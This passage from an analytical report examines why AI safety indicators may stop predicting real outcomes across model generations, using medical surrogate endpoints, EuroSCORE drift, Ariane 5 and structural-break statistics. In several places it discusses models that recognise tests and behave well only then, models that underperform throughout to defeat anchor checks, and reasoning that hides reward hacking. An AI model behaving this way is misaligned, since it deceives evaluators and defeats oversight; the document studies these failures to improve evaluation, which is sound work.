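Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the coefficients depend on the policy. A developer could try the same with the line OpenAI fitted between test scores and production rates, letting its slope and intercept each depend on one training choice, such as the amount of reinforcement learning. But the formula would then have four unknowns, and fitting them would use all four releases, leaving none to check it. Releases also differ in far more than one training choice.

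The analogy with economics fails in several places, and one of these differences makes AI easier to study. Economists can't rerun 1997 with less securitisation, but an AI developer can keep an old model and run it on a new test, or train two small models that differ in a single respect, as Google did to study training pressure on written reasoning.

Other differences make the problem harder for AI. Lucas could work out how people would respond to a new policy by assuming that they still wanted the same things. Training can change a model's dispositions, so there may be no fixed aims from which to predict its new behaviour. An indicator can also fail simply because models become more capable, even if no one adapts. Lucas acknowledged that technological change could also shift an economic relationship, but he treated it as random drift, separate from the effects of policy.

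The direction of the error is also less predictable for AI. Mortgage models underestimated defaults because lenders profited from loans that looked safer than they were. Where a developer gains from a reassuring score, an analyst should likewise expect the score to understate risk. But no such incentive determines how a model reacts when it recognises a test, so that reaction could make the score overstate or understate risk.

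## Indicators that failed to carry over in medicine and engineering

Medical researchers can deliberately test the relationship between an indicator and an outcome, whereas economists usually have to wait for one to break. They give a treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group, then measure both the indicator and the outcome. Decades of such trials give a fairly clear idea of when an indicator stops working.

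### Surrogate endpoints

Trials that count deaths or heart attacks can take years and require thousands of patients. To save time, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, cholesterol levels can stand in for heart attacks, and tumour shrinkage for survival.

In 1996, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A valid surrogate has to correlate with the outcome, which is usually easy to check. It also has to capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome, which is much harder. They describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

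- The surrogate is a by-product of the disease and doesn't lead to the outcome, so changing it does nothing for the patient.
- The disease harms patients by several routes, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate then overstates the benefit.
- The drug works by a route that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate misses the benefit.
- The drug has other effects that have nothing to do with the disease. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most important case.

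Suppose a disease kills 10 patients in 100, six of them through a causal pathway that includes the surrogate. Drug A halves the deaths from that pathway, so seven patients die. Drug B has the same effect on the surrogate but also poisons the heart, which kills four more, so 11 die. Trials of drug A would validate the surrogate, and drug B would then pass the same test even though more patients die with it than with no treatment.

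A similar failure occurred with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat had almost four times the risk of dying from heart problems, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed it well. But when researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in heart attack survivors, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. By then, more than 200,000 Americans a year were taking one of these drugs or a similar third one.

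### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. People with higher HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. Researchers gave 15,067 patients a standard cholesterol drug and added torcetrapib for half of them. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review of drugs of this type, torcetrapib raised average HDL from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, or by 72%, and cut LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%.

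Both indicators therefore pointed to a large benefit, but the researchers stopped the trial early because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse. Their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher, and their death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, after a median of 550 days.

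The cause of the harm is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood, which suggests a harmful effect unrelated to cholesterol. But the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. HDL would be a bad surrogate for the whole class of drugs if blocking CETP caused the harm, but it might still be a good one for another CETP drug if the salt disturbance did.

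Artery scans, which measure the disease more directly than HDL does, were less misleading. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial in which 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol had ultrasound scans of their neck arteries over two years. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52%, but the arteries were no healthier than with the comparison treatment. The scans would have given reason to doubt the drug's benefit, though they could not have revealed the extra deaths.

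Only a very large trial could detect the higher death rate with torcetrapib. Going by the published figures, about 0.7% of patients died without the drug and 1.1% with it. In a trial of 1,000 patients, we would expect three or four deaths in one group and five or six in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. AI developers have the same difficulty with rare misbehaviour.

### From one class of drug to another

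In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming conclude that the validation of a surrogate outcome applies only to particular drugs or classes of drugs. It may not even apply to another drug in the same class.

The range of drugs for which a surrogate is validated can grow, as it did for blood pressure. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for low-dose diuretics because trials had shown that these drugs lowered it and also prevented strokes and deaths. They warned that it could mislead for newer drugs, such as calcium channel blockers. By 2020, they were citing it as a properly validated surrogate for trials of blood pressure drugs in general. Such validation requires analyzing many completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and more trials of diuretics alone would not have been enough.

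Cholesterol has had a more mixed record. In 50 early trials of diets and drugs that lowered it, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, leaving total deaths about 1% higher. A later Scandinavian trial of the drug simvastatin found a 30% fall in total deaths.

Regulators now accept lower LDL cholesterol as the basis for some drug approvals. Steinzor (2026), in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved enlicitide in July 2026 for adults with high cholesterol, based on two trials in which the drug cut LDL by 56% and 59%. Enlicitide targets a protein called PCSK9, as does another drug, inclisiran. 2 Minute Medicine (2026), in an article on the first results of the ORION-4 trial, reports that inclisiran has since passed the harder test of reducing cardiovascular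 events. This strengthens the case for enlicitide, although enlicitide could still have side effects of its own.

Lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, looked just as promising. Genetic studies, which are much stronger evidence than a correlation, had long supported it as a cause of heart disease (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). But in the first large trial of a drug aimed at it, with 8,323 patients, pelacarsen did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. The drug did lower lipoprotein(a), by an average of 78% (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). The result shows that a well-supported cause can still be a poor surrogate for a particular drug in particular patients. The particle may still be harmful, since the treatment may have come too late for patients who already had heart disease.

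### Chemotherapy and immunotherapy

Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Much of their experience with it came from chemotherapy, which attacks tumour cells directly. Checkpoint inhibitors instead release a brake on the immune system, and some of their benefit comes long after treatment starts.

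*Evaluation of classical clinical endpoints as surrogates for overall survival* pooled 27 trials with 10,300 patients. When the same share of patients had gone six months without their cancer progressing, more were alive at 18 months with checkpoint inhibitors than with chemotherapy. This is concept shift, and a rule fitted to chemotherapy would have underestimated immunotherapy's benefit, the opposite of the error with torcetrapib.

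A surrogate can also fail to predict which treatments in a class work best. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials* combined 61 trials of checkpoint inhibitors in a total of 36,034 patients. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the treatments' effects on overall survival that is explained by their effects on progression-free survival.

| Treatment | R² |
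|---|---|
| Checkpoint inhibitor with chemotherapy | 0.74 |
| Checkpoint inhibitor alone | 0.58 |
| Checkpoint inhibitor with other treatments | 0.01 to 0.22, depending on the measure |

The surrogate worked best when the treatment included chemotherapy, but every treatment in the table also included a checkpoint inhibitor, so 0.74 is not a figure for chemotherapy alone. The estimates also vary between analyses. DeMets and colleagues cite a review of 24 smaller trials in which the correlation was 0.42, equivalent to an R² of about 0.18. The confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.81, so the strength of the relationship remained very uncertain.

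These figures compare treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that surrogates usually work for individual patients but less often for treatments. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with, so a drug that shrinks more tumours won't necessarily lengthen lives.

The same problem exists for AI. Models that score well on a safety test may also behave well in use because their developers are careful in many ways. That correlation doesn't show that a new training method that raises the score will improve behaviour. To find out, a developer would have to make many different changes to the training and measure how each one affects both the score and the behaviour. The cancer researchers had 67 such comparisons, while OpenAI's study of production rates covered four releases.

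Surrogates can also fail because of how they are measured. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* discusses a breast cancer trial in which everolimus lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not lengthen overall survival. One possible reason is that more of the frail patients left the everolimus group early because of side effects. The remaining patients would then have been healthier on average, which would make the drug look better than it was.

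### Limiting a surrogate to a stated use

The FDA relies on an assessment only within a stated "context of use", such as a particular disease. *Challenges and opportunities for designing clinical trials for antibody mediated rejection* explains how this applies to transplant patients. Researchers want to use a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the real outcome, because a transplanted organ can take years to fail. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, but it gives full approval only after the developer shows that the treatment improves the real outcome.

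*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* describes a ranking of surrogates by Fleming and a colleague. Even a fully validated surrogate is valid only "for a specific disease setting and class of interventions". Surrogates one grade lower are "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", with the same restriction.

The FDA's practice is looser than this suggests. According to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, the FDA approved cancer drugs based on surrogates about 194 times between 1992 and 2019. About a third of these approvals were the first to use that surrogate for that type of cancer, and for those the evidence linking it to survival was often weak or missing. Looser rules get useful drugs to patients years earlier, but *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate the benefit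 of treatment by more than 40% on average.

A similar label for an AI indicator would list the outcome, training methods and deployment settings it has been validated for. The hard part would be defining a class of training methods. Chemists can establish that two drugs block the same protein, but nobody has an equally good way to tell whether two training recipes will affect a model's behaviour in the same way. Even the early and late checkpoints from a single o3 run behaved very differently on the honesty task.

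### How EuroSCORE drifted

An indicator can also lose accuracy gradually, without any new drug or sudden change. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery from facts known before the operation, such as age and other illnesses. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* reports that researchers built the first version in 1999 from data on 14,781 patients in eight European countries.

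*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how it later performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

The predicted death rate rose because the patients' recorded risk factors got worse, while the actual death rate fell, presumably because surgery and aftercare improved. The model couldn't account for better care because care wasn't one of its inputs.

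Overestimating risk can hide bad performance. In 2011, a hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5% would have seemed to perform much better than EuroSCORE predicted, even though its death rate was nearly twice the average.

The simplest fix is recalibration, which keeps the model's ranking of patients but adjusts the predicted risks. Based on the averages in the table, the odds of death at the start were about 0.72 times what EuroSCORE predicted, falling to about 0.35 times by the end. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% therefore had an actual risk of roughly 7.4% at the start and 3.7% at the end. A single correction would not have lasted, since the one for 2001 would have lowered the 7.6% prediction for 2011 only to 5.6%, still twice the observed rate.

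Researchers went further in EuroSCORE II, using new data from 22,381 patients to recalculate the weight of each risk factor. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* found a death rate of 3.65% at one hospital, where the old logistic version predicted 6.60% and the new one 3.51%. But the new version overestimated deaths among low-risk patients, predicting 1.29% when 0.7% died. In another group of 7,161 patients, *Is the EuroSCORE II reliable to estimate operative mortality among octogenarians?* found 23% fewer deaths than the old version predicted and 10% more than the new one predicted, though the second difference could be due to chance.

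Results from a Dutch hospital look worse for the new model. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* reports that 2.4% of patients there died, while the median predicted risk was 1.6% with EuroSCORE II and 10.7% with the old logistic version. Some of EuroSCORE II's apparent underestimate may come from comparing a median prediction with an average death rate, because a few very sick patients pull the average predicted risk above the median.

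More sophisticated statistical methods don't prevent drift. Researchers fitted several models of kidney injury, including a neural network, to American hospital data from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. All of the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although they still ranked patients about as well as before. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, for instance if doctors give extra care to patients with high scores.

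EuroSCORE was easy to recalibrate because the outcome it predicts, death, was common and quick to appear. Those 317,292 operations included roughly 10,000 deaths, enough to measure the error precisely in any single year. An AI developer could recalibrate an indicator of common misbehaviour in much the same way after each release, but it would have almost no outcomes for recalibrating an indicator of severe harm.

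### Ariane 5

Engineers face a similar problem when they reuse a component that worked well elsewhere. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure step by step.

Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

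During those seconds, the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. To limit the load on the computer, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three could never get too large. For the speed-related variable, that was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. If the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, it could have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

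When the number became too large, the reserve unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, because it ran the same software. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engines to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

This was extrapolation because the dangerous value could not occur on Ariane 4's path, so more successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed nothing about it. The reserve unit protected against random hardware faults, but it didn't help here because it had the same design error as the main unit.

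The engineers could have found the error before launch. They had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to simulate the units instead, partly because they considered them already fully qualified. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

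The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended identifying every hidden assumption about the values a component will receive and checking those assumptions against the component's limits. AI developers can do part of this by recording which task lengths, tools and token budgets their tests covered. Ariane's engineers knew the new flight path in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything users will ask it to do.

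### When a better replacement still needs testing

One response to such failures is to reject old evidence once anything changes. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say one can reasonably object that this is too strict. Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant.

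Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that a seemingly cautious way of assessing a new system can give results that are too optimistic. In this method, engineers who are certain that the new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces start by assuming that it is only as reliable, then update that belief as test results come in.

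A small invented example shows why. Engineers think the old system fails either once in 10,000 uses or once in 100 uses, with equal probability. The new system is certainly no worse, and it passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Two assumptions are consistent with this:

| Assumption about the new system | Expected failure rate before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| It has exactly the old system's failure rate | 0.00505 | 0.00010 |
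| It fails once in 1,000 uses if the old system failed once in 100, and otherwise matches it | 0.00055 | 0.00036 |

The second assumption looks better before testing because it replaces a system that fails once in 100 uses with one that fails once in 1,000, but after 1,000 clean tests it gives a failure rate 3.6 times as high as the first. A system that fails once in 100 uses has almost no chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the clean results rule it out and leave only the very reliable possibility. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes them all about 37% of the time, so the engineers can't rule it out.

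In Bayesian terms, the mistake is to use the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst estimate consistent with what the engineers know. In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about 1,000 times per million uses. The table gives the new system's expected failures per million uses after tests with no failures.

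| Clean tests | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

The gap grows with testing. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the seemingly cautious method gives an estimate a third of the worst case, even if the engineers are certain of the improvement. If they are only 90% sure, the worst case is about 13 times the naive estimate, and no amount of testing can bring the worst case below 86. Littlewood and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and acknowledge that worst-case estimates may be too pessimistic to use directly. Worst-case estimates are still useful for checking how optimistic another method is.

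The mathematics also covers a single system that moves to a new environment believed to be no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case in which that belief was wrong. The mathematics applies equally to an AI model that moves from a chat window to a product with tools.

AI developers will rarely be close to certain that a new model is no worse than its predecessor. Safety scores have both risen and fallen between versions of the same model family. According to Salako and colleagues, such a claim has a stronger basis when engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor. The combined system should then fail only on some of the occasions when the old one would have failed. A developer that adds a filter to an unchanged model can make a similar argument, as long as the filter doesn't cause new failures or encourage users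 to take more risks. This argument doesn't apply to a newly trained model, which can fail on requests that its predecessor handled well.

All these calculations assume that the tests represent real use. If a model recognises tests, passing them may be very weak evidence that it is safe. In the small example, suppose the new model has exactly the old failure rate, but a model that fails once in 100 real uses never fails in a test. That model is certain to pass all 1,000 tests, while the safer model passes them all about 90% of the time. The expected failure rate stays near 0.005, about 50 times what the engineers would calculate if they assumed the tests represented real use.

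## Detecting a break with few generations

Engineers can test a replacement system thousands of times, but each AI model adds only one data point on the relationship between an indicator and an outcome. Economists have standard tests for whether such a relationship has changed, but they designed those tests for much longer records.

### Testing for a break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the best-known test in 1960. It suits an analyst who already knows when a break might have happened, for instance because a developer changed its training method. The analyst fits one line to all the models, then separate lines to the models before and after the change. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic, which in simpler notation is:

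F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after) / k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (n − 2k)]

SSR is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, n is the number of models, and k is the number of coefficients (two for a straight line). Separate lines always fit at least as well as a single one, so F compares the improvement with what chance would explain. If nothing has changed, F follows a known distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

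Suppose an analyst has four older and four newer models. A single line fitted to all eight leaves an SSR of 1.0, and separate lines for each generation leave a total of 0.2. F is then (0.8 / 2) / (0.2 / 4) = 8, which is above the 5% threshold of 6.94, so the analyst concludes that the line differs between generations. With only two models in each generation, the test can't be run, because each separate line fits its two points perfectly and n − 2k is zero.

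Chow also devised a forecast test that needs only one new model. The analyst fits the line to the older models, predicts the outcome for the new one and checks whether the result falls inside this interval:

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here n is the number of older models, and s is their typical scatter around the line. The new model's score is x, the average old score is x̄, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the old scores from x̄. The interval therefore widens as x moves away from x̄. The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n − 2 for a line.

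### Why three models are too few

In the earlier invented example, the formula predicted an uplift of 2.2 for a model that scored 60, and a human trial found 3.5. Suppose the older models' scores were evenly spread between 20 and 40, and their uplifts scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows what the forecast test could detect under these assumptions.

| Older models | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier (95%) | Interval for the new model | Chance of detecting an uplift of 3.5 |
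|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | −0.9 to 5.3 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.6 | over 99% |

With three models, the test misses the error of 1.3 two times in three, even though that error is 13 times the scatter. The multiplier is so large because three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter and can easily lie close to a line by chance. OpenAI's lines for predicting production rates from test scores had this problem. If the three models used to fit such a line typically lie within 20% of it, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of 14 without failing the test.

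Failing to detect a break is therefore weak evidence of stability. Suppose an analyst thinks a break of this size has a 50% probability. If a test based on three older models finds no break, that probability falls only to 41%. The same result with ten models would nearly rule out a break this large, but a ten-model test would still miss a smaller break, in which true uplift changes to 2.7, about a third of the time.

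Ten models may also hold much less information than ten independent ones. Models from one developer share data, training methods and often a common ancestor, so they tend to miss the line in the same direction. A standard approximation for the effective number of models is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two families of five models and a correlation of 0.6, the ten models provide about as much information as three independent ones. An analyst who uses the multiplier for ten models will get far too narrow an interval and will raise false alarms. Related models can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed breaks.

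### Searching for an unknown date

An analyst who doesn't know when the relationship changed can run Chow's test at every possible date and take the largest F statistic. The largest of many statistics is often high by chance, so the threshold for significance has to be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution used to set it. For one coefficient, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 for a date fixed in advance to 8.85, so a statistic of 6 would no longer be significant. The higher threshold also applies if the analyst chose the date because the newer models looked odd.

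Zivot simulated 200 observations with a large shift after the hundredth, and the search placed the break at observation 101. The forecast test also detected the shift easily when it used the first 100 observations to predict the rest. When it used the first 175 to predict the last 25, it missed the shift, because 75 of those 175 observations came from after the break. A developer that refits its trend line after every release, without first testing the old line against the new result, can miss a break in the same way.

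The search for a break has to skip dates near either end of the data, where one of the two lines would be fitted to too few points. Andrews recommends leaving out 15% at each end. The newest model is always at the end, so this method can't detect a break there, which is the break that matters most to a developer about to release that model.

The thresholds can also be wrong. They perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the noise varies, as O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found in *Testing Parameter Stability*. Benchmark scores that climb steadily from one release to the next are persistent in this sense. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend simulating the thresholds from the data instead.

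The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks by choosing the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error. Each segment needs enough observations to fit its own line, so their method needs even more data.

### False alarms and delay

An analyst who monitors a relationship as data arrive can keep a CUSUM, a running total of the forecast errors. While the relationship holds, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero.

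In a version common in factories, the analyst divides each error by its usual standard deviation, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a total that can't fall below zero. A second total tracks errors in the opposite direction. The alarm goes off when either total passes a threshold.

| Threshold | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
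|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only a little, which is worthwhile if readings are frequent. Ten readings take only ten weeks if production rates are measured weekly. But if there is one reading per release and a release every three months, ten readings take two and a half years, and the developer will have replaced the model ten times by then.

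A CUSUM mainly detects a change in the line's intercept. If the slope changes so that the line is too low for high-scoring models and too high for low-scoring ones, the errors can cancel, leaving the total near zero. A CUSUM also misses a change in how widely the errors scatter. Detecting that requires a separate running total of squared errors.

Businesses that build on someone else's model face the same trade-off. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that these businesses test each update against their own requirements before adopting it. The paper warns that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms and lenient ones may hide serious regressions. Chishti and colleagues set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

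### A break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-studied break in AI data is in ability alone. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but its analysis uses only the 17 that set a new record. The best-fitting pair of connected lines bends on 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

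The evidence for a bend is moderate. A line with a bend made the data about six times as probable as a single straight line did, after a penalty for the extra coefficients. The date of the bend is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, and its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single breakpoint.

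Epoch AI found the break using data that extended 20 months past it. An analyst would have struggled to see it much sooner. By late October 2024, the faster trend had added only about 4 points to the frontier, and the uncertainty range for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released that month was 10 points wide.

The rival account is that the index follows two separate trends. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures of ability, two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left "limited statistical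 power to detect a break". In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

The dates don't fit this account well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* uses a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It points out that the faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before o1-preview was released in September, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. The method may explain part of the discrepancy. It fits two connected lines, which can't show a sudden jump, so if ability did jump in September 2024, the best-fitting bend would tend to come earlier.

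Other curves fit too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models task length as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning. The fit to 15 models implies that growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. The paper offers this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast. At least on Epoch AI's index, the record-setting model of June 2026 was still on the straight-line trend for reasoning models.

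Whether the first reasoning models count as a break also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a non-reasoning record-setter in mid-September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini's score of 136.6 falls inside it. Three months later o1 scored 142.7, well above the upper limit, which was about 139 by then. But Epoch AI's interval relies partly on models released after o1-mini. An analyst in September 2024 had five non-reasoning record-setters, and a line through their current scores gives a 95% interval of 124 to 134, which excludes o1-mini. This second interval is too narrow, however, because it treats every score as exact, while the uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone covers 9 points.

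### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined whether a single model had broken a trend. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some observers had judged the two models equal, partly because they relied on nearly saturated tests and on some results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

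Whether Mythos Preview breaks the trend in general ability depends on which models define the trend. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Ramez Naam calculated that it breaks the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all developers, because Anthropic had only moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the calculation is meaningful.

All of these are breaks in how fast scores rise over time, which may or may not break the relationship between indicator and risk. Under the earlier invented rule, scores could rise twice as fast while a score of 50 still meant a risk of 0.67%. The rule could also fail while scores rose at a constant rate. But when scores rise faster, a validation goes out of date sooner. The frontier takes about 14 months to move 10 points beyond the validated range at the index's old pace, and about 8 months at the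 new one.

Real outcomes don't clearly show whether Mythos Preview changed the relationship as well. At 21 organisations, newly recorded serious software vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The model may be much better at finding them, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and Epoch AI concludes that higher spending may explain much of the increase.

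### Checks that don't need severe outcomes

Some checks work even with few generations because they use many answers from each model. They can't establish that a score still indicates the same level of harm, but they can reveal some of the ways it might not.

The check that takes the least work is to keep the same anchor questions in every version of a test and rerun them on an old model. If the model's weights are the same and its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test software, the grader or the serving system has changed. Testers can then compare a new model's results on the anchor questions with its results on the other questions, which is a partial check of measurement invariance.

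Epoch AI's index relies on a similar link. According to Globaia, which republishes the index, Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks and refits the whole index as results arrive. Old scores can therefore shift by a few points, so anyone who sets a risk threshold on such an index has to recalculate the threshold after each refit.

Anchors fail to detect a model that underperforms throughout. They also make a new model look stronger than it is if they have leaked into its training data.

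Another check is to track two indicators that should agree. In Google's small training run, the warning was that mentions of hacking and signs of it in the solutions moved in opposite directions. Suppose two indicators, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63. A gap of 1.3 is about twice that, so it is unusual even if neither reading is unusual by itself.

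A gap between the two indicators doesn't show which one has changed. There may also be no gap if both fail for the same reason, for instance because they share a grader or the model recognises both as tests.

### Drift under an unchanged name

A model can also change without a new release. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 with no change of version. Comparing results from two dates is informative only if the analyst knows how much they vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

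Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, borrows its safeguards from laboratory measurement:

- A null test compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference.
- Known doses of drift, which Kaplan created by fine-tuning models on increasing shares of subtly harmful medical advice, show how sensitive the instrument is.
- A breakdown of the noise shows whether to spend money on more questions or on a better AI judge. More questions helped more.
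- When the instrument finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

Two of its three sets of questions cover self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Each set has 30 questions, with six wordings of each. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, rather than the 180 wordings, as the independent units because wordings of the same question are related, just as ten related models don't count as ten independent ones.

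The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, but it missed most of the drift in one of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, when that model reasoned before answering. Its answers then looked normal even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. The model's internal activations had also moved steadily. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose drift that a test with reasoning on had missed.

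Kaplan tested only two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so it is uncertain how well the instrument would detect a real update from a provider. The instrument also misses traits that its questions don't cover, errors that its judge can't detect, and models that behave well only when they detect a test.

All of these checks can miss a new ability. In the earlier two-step attack, only step B improved. Anchor items for step A would give the same results as before, two indicators of step A would still agree, and the model's disposition could be unchanged, yet the attack would be twelve times as likely to succeed.

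### Agreeing on a response in advance

Detecting a failed prediction is of little use if people then argue about whether it matters. Bank regulators avoided part of that argument by setting the consequences in advance. Under a 1996 rule from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank's actual daily losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts how many times its losses exceed the estimate over 250 trading days, and that count determines a multiplier for the capital it must hold.

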